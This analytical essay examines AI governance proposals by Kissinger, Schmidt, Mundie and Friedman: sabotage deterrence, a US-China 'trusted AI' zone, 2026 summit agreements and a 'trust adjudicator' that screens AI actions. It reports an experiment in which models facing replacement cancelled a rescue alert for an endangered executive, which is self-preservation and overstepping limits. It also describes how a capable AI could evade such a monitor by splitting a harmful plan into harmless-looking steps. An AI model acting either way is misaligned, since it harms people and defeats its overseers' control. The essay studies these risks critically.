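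The proposal is hard to reconcile with what Schmidt had written a few months earlier. The Foreign Affairs essay says that states will find it hard to know how far their rivals have got, and it treats sabotage as one of the things that would make them race. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that spying is fairly easy. It says that an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the workplace messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Both descriptions could be correct at different times. Spying may be easy while AI developers work like ordinary software companies, but a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to move the work to the isolated networks and bunkers that the earlier essay describes. That would make it harder for rivals to do the spying that the proposal depends on.

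*Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts deterrence among the promising alternatives to a race but finds similar weaknesses. Threats of sabotage could escalate into war. They would also probably slow AI down without stopping it for good; Iran, for example, went on enriching uranium after the Stuxnet attack. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

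### Mundie turns to trade

Mundie preferred to offer states something they would want to join. Friedman's September 2025 New York Times column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, relies heavily on conversations with him. Mundie wants the US and China to set up three working groups, as the US and the Soviet Union did for nuclear arms control. One would work out how to apply a common system for judging trustworthiness to different AI models, another would draft laws, and the third would persuade other countries to join. Each AI system would contain what Mundie calls a trust adjudicator, which approves or blocks an action before the system carries it out. Countries that accepted the rules would form a zone of trusted AI, and anyone who wanted to trade or connect with it would have to comply.

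Friedman argues for the zone on commercial grounds. He asks readers to imagine that the best artificial hip is Chinese and contains an AI that constantly collects data about its owner. He would not want one without an agreement on how such devices must behave. He fears that as AI spreads into more products, the United States and China could end up trading little except soybeans and soy sauce.

The plan also takes into account that governments built and owned nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI and some release models that anyone can download. A company that might ignore a diplomatic declaration would take notice if it stood to lose customers in both America and China.

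But trade would do little to resolve the security dilemma. A government secretly building a superintelligence to defeat its rivals would have no need to export it. Mundie's zone is better suited to dealing with unsafe products and criminal misuse, while Schmidt's deterrence is better suited to restraining governments' ambitions. Countries could in principle adopt both, but their officials would find it hard to design a safety layer together while their intelligence services prepared to corrupt each other's training data.

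### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Spectator judged that this and other efforts fell "miles short" of what was needed, and described that year's AI meetings between the US and China as unproductive. Under President Trump, the emphasis shifted to winning, and when he signed an order in July 2025 to build AI infrastructure faster, he declared that America had started the AI race and would win it.

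Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026. Stan reported that they discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held further talks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. In Washington, the leaders reached an agreement that set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

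*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the agreement, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Trump prefers to call the whole technology "super intelligence", so the dialogue's American title does not mean it is about machines more capable than people.

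Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

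On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that two days later the two governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange methods for testing models.

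Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but the United States had tightened limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

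None of these announcements obliges either state to declare training runs or admit inspectors, so they do not provide the verification that stable restraint requires. They could still help. If an AI escaped from its developer and attacked computers abroad, the victim might mistake the attack for sabotage by a foreign government, especially if both governments had adopted the deterrence that Schmidt proposes. A quick message could correct the mistake. Exchanging test methods might also persuade both governments that a race is dangerous. Mundie told Friedman that Chinese experts often seem more worried about AI's dangers than many people in American industry or government.

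The exchange of test methods is a small step towards the technical working group Mundie proposed. Nothing like his proposed trading zone exists yet, and the new chip restrictions run counter to the idea.

The broadest commitment so far came after the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to all of both countries' armed forces. But Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. It is also unclear what "involved" means, since the word could describe a general who spends a day considering the alternatives or an officer who has five seconds to approve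 a machine's recommendation. Neither government can easily find out which happens in the other's command posts.

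## Giving machines human values

A person who approves every decision can catch a machine's mistakes, but not if the machine works too fast or too obscurely for anyone to follow. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie therefore want the machine's own judgment to be sound. They decide against redesigning people to keep up with machines and conclude that people must "find ways to make them more like us" (p. 190, quoted in Losey).

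### What machines would have to learn

*Genesis* argues that humanity needs to understand its own nature better and then "attempt to encode these understandings in our machines". Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect this to be harder than the engineering, because they do not think good and evil are self-evident. Balakrishnan quotes their description of agreeing on values as "the philosophical, diplomatic and legal task of the century". They can hold this view without being relativists, since they can believe that some acts are wrong and still think that people have to argue about which ones.

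However, human nature is a doubtful model for AI. In the chapter on security, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie trust AI to mediate between states because they expect it to rise above human self-interest. A machine with every human trait would be a poor mediator, so someone has to choose which traits to pass on.

Genesis also recommends developing AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions", which Publishers Weekly called "a vague cop-out". The phrase deserves the criticism, since people's convictions conflict, but the book does address this. The Washington Times quotes its view that no culture should expect to dictate the morality of the machines another culture relies on. Machines would have to learn different legal, moral and religious rules for each country, and ideally for each user and "for every conceivable inquiry, task, situation, and context", all within "baseline constraints".

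The baseline is vague too. Few governments would object to a rule that no AI may help a murderer, but some would object to a rule that no AI may help persecute a religious minority, and forcing it on them would mean dictating to another culture. A baseline that every government accepts would not protect people from their own government, while a stricter one would have to rest on a particular morality. Balakrishnan reports that Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie want regulators to ensure that training data is democratic and inclusive, which a one-party state could fairly call a foreign value.

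Genesis is more convincing when it warns against training an AI to understand people and then "sitting back and hoping that it respects us". Friedman quotes a Bloomberg report on an experiment that supports this warning. Researchers working with Anthropic told leading AI models that an executive was about to replace them with a model that had different goals. The models then learned that the executive was lying unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. They could cancel the rescue alert, but their instructions allowed this only for false alarms. More than half cancelled it anyway, though they plainly understood that the executive needed help. One called the cancellation "a clear strategic necessity". The scenario was artificial, so it cannot show how often models would behave like this in ordinary use.

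Given such risks, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie would rather have no AGI than an unaligned one. In Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), the interviewer asked Mundie why he didn't want to shut development down. He replied that unless every actor on the planet was certain to stop, it was "a lost cause". Yet he said his own plan, a system of trust among willing countries, would "at least try to slow down" uncontrolled development elsewhere. He was holding a halt to a stricter standard than his own plan, which he accepted might only partly succeed. He could defend the difference, because countries that halt alone give up AI's benefits, while countries that join his system keep them. That is a reason to prefer his plan, but it doesn't show that a partial halt would achieve nothing.

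### The trust adjudicator

Mundie told Marketplace that he began discussing long-term policy with Sam Altman and others at OpenAI about six years earlier, and often asked them what alignment meant. He and a few others concluded that only an AI could govern AIs in the long run. He regarded the industry's guidelines and guardrails as short-term measures, and spent about four years of his own time on a broader design. He says the high-level proposals in *Genesis* come from that work. Some of those involved have built prototypes.

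At the centre of the design is the trust adjudicator, which would work in three steps:

1. A person or an AI proposes an action.
2. The adjudicator compares the action with the country's written law. Where there is no written law on the matter, it turns to doxa, the unwritten beliefs about right conduct that members of a society share.
3. It allows the action or blocks it.

In a mailing-list post, *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, MacFie quotes a talk in which one of the two men calls the device "a wrapper around an existing AI". It would monitor the AI's inputs and attempted outputs, and sign the outputs it permits. The rules would be kept in "a giant curated wiki", with a page for each country. People chosen by each country would fill in its page without negotiating with anyone else.

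The wiki turns the book's idea of country-specific rules into something engineers could build, and it postpones the task of agreeing on values. But a wrapper restrains an AI without making it more like its makers, so the AI's aims may be as alien as before. Anyone who downloads the AI can also run it without the wrapper. Lang's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* records that Mundie accepted at an Oxford event in January 2025 that open models would need some policing through technical controls.

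When Mundie discussed *Genesis* in Oxford, Christopher Summerfield, a professor there, asked how an AI could keep to human values if it lacked the senses and instincts through which people recognise them. Mundie suggested anchoring the AI's limits in "doxa", which Lang describes as cross-cultural, internalised and ineffable assumptions that societies need to function. Because such assumptions cannot be written down, a machine would have to learn them from examples, as children do. The passages that The Washington Times and Losey quote from the book do not contain the word "doxa", though the book's "informal" rules cover similar ground.

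Descriptions of doxa also differ on whether it is the same everywhere. Friedman calls it a set of "universal moral and ethical principles", such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life. The publisher's summary of *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (Mundie, 2025) equates it with "cultural norms" and lists natural law as a separate, third source of rules. The difference would matter to a doctor treating a dying patient whose family wants to hide the diagnosis. Every society values honesty, but societies disagree about what it requires here, so universal principles are too general to settle the question. Local norms would settle it, but the answer would vary by country.

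### One request in two countries

Suppose a reporter asks an AI agent to publish documents proving that a minister took bribes. In country A, no law forbids publishing them, so the adjudicator turns to doxa. Honesty favours publication, and fairness might require giving the minister a chance to reply. Once the reporter has given the minister that chance, the adjudicator approves the request and the agent publishes the documents.

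In country B, insulting an official is a crime even if the accusation is true. The adjudicator checks the written law first, so it blocks the request without consulting doxa, even if most people in B believe that the public should know about bribery. If B's law also lets the police search for the reporter's source, the adjudicator will approve an officer's request for an AI to carry out that search. The adjudicator would apply unjust laws that human officials sometimes choose not to enforce.

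In his column, Friedman rules out asking China to adopt American laws or America to adopt Chinese ones, because "That would never work." This is realistic diplomacy, but it means accepting what happens in country B. The version with natural law might avoid this, since philosophers use that term for moral rules that hold regardless of what a government enacts. If natural law overrode statutes, the adjudicator could refuse to enforce B's statute, but B's government would then have little reason to install the adjudicator.

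The adjudicator could be intrusive in country A too. No law covers most of what people do in a day, so doxa would apply to nearly all of it, and Friedman says the adjudicator would judge actions by humans as well as by machines. A strict one might refuse to send a kind but untrue message to a friend. *Genesis* ties dignity to the freedom to choose good over evil, and a device that blocks the bad choice in advance takes away some of that freedom. An ordinary law leaves people more of it, because they can still break the law and answer for it.

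Now suppose the reporter lives in B but publishes on a website in A. In the talk that MacFie quotes, an AI follows the rules of the country in whose "virtual sovereign environment" it is operating, but this action takes place in both countries. If either country can block it, B's censors decide what people in A may read. If only A's law counts, anyone, including fraudsters, can escape an inconvenient rule by working through a more lenient country.

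Mundie told Thoman that reconciling the rules of different societies is a "complex, high-dimensional problem", which AI is good at and people are not. AI could help where the rules are merely complicated. But when one country protects what another punishes, no computation can satisfy both laws, and somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

A shared system is easier to build where countries already agree, as recent work at Stanford University also suggests. Mundie and Friedman spoke there on 20 January 2026. The Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) described their ideas as part of a new initiative across several departments to research AI trust frameworks. Starling Lab's *Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie on AI* (2026), an account by one of the hosts, instead promotes the lab's own method of cryptographically sealing information from the moment it is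 captured. The method can help show that a photograph is authentic, but not whether an action is right.

By July, Pentland had joined a group of Stanford, Berkeley and MIT faculty who want to make AI agents trustworthy in trade and finance, according to *Trusted AI* (Pentland, 2026). Pentland describes the group's task as working out the details of a recent agreement between the United States and China, although Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI in May. Pentland sees a reasonably clear technical path because centuries of international practice have produced general agreement about how trade should work. Aligning AI with different cultures is harder, and regulation in that area is moving more slowly. None of these accounts reports a set of moral rules or a test of an adjudicator.

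### An AI to check the AI

Even if every country agreed on the rules, the adjudicator would itself be an AI that somebody had to align. Mundie acknowledged to Marketplace that using an AI to govern AIs "leads you to a whole other set of questions". He told Thoman that engineers could fine-tune special versions to focus on protecting human civilisation. He also argued that society cannot leave the rules to the best efforts of each developer. A specialised checker might be easier to align than a general-purpose agent. Engineers could test it on many known cases, and a harmful action would get through only if both systems failed.

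How much protection the adjudicator gives depends on how many actions it reviews, how many of them are harmful, and how often it errs. If AI systems proposed a billion actions a day and one in 10,000 were harmful, an adjudicator that caught 99% of the harmful ones would stop 99,000 a day and miss 1,000. If it also wrongly blocked one harmless action in a thousand, it would block about a million harmless actions a day.

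Mundie complained in Oxford that people expect AI to be infallible but tolerate frequent human mistakes, such as in driving. Compared with human performance, a 99% reduction in fraud or accidents would be a great success. That rate would be much less comforting if one of the missed actions helped somebody release an engineered virus.

The calculation also assumes that harmful actions slip through by chance. A superintelligence with its own aims could look for the kinds of action the adjudicator misses, or divide a plan into steps that each seem harmless. A weaker adjudicator might not recognise the plan, and one as capable as the AI it was checking would be just as hard to align. Lang reports that Summerfield raised a related worry. AI's reliability has lagged behind its power in the past, and he wondered what a superintelligence might do before reliability caught up, even with Mundie's architecture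 in place.

Philipp Koralus, who hosted the Oxford event, doubted that a single AI could embody the wisdom of the masses. He argued that collective intelligence arises when many independent agents interact and adapt, and he would rather give each citizen a personal AI adviser. Mundie replied that his architecture would accommodate many competing developers, so a philosopher king was unlikely to emerge without rivals. This answers the fear of a single ruling AI, but the plan in the talk MacFie quotes is for everyone to build "one mechanism", so all the competing systems would share any flaw in it.

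### Fables and character

A model with good values of its own would depend less on a checker. Friedman reports that in early 2025 Mundie and some colleagues used 200 fables from two countries to teach a language model basic moral reasoning, as one might teach a young child. Friedman himself learned that lying was wrong from the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, which an early biographer probably invented.

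Mundie said that the experiment was small but "showed promise". Friedman's column does not name the countries or the model, and it describes no test or results. Without these details, readers cannot judge this claim, because most language models have already been trained on many fables. Mundie would need to compare the model before and after the training, on dilemmas unlike those in the fables. He would also need to check how the model acts, since a model can state a moral without following it.

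The wiki's list of national rules covers only the cases its writers foresaw. Fables could help with other cases, because a story can show why a rule matters and a model might apply that reason to a new case. But the model might also fail to apply a tale about a fox to its own conduct.

Under the proposal in *Genesis*, a machine would also need more than a single good character, because it would have to change many of its rules between countries and users while keeping the same baseline everywhere. Training that works only in narrow contexts might be enough for some of the local rules, but not for the baseline.
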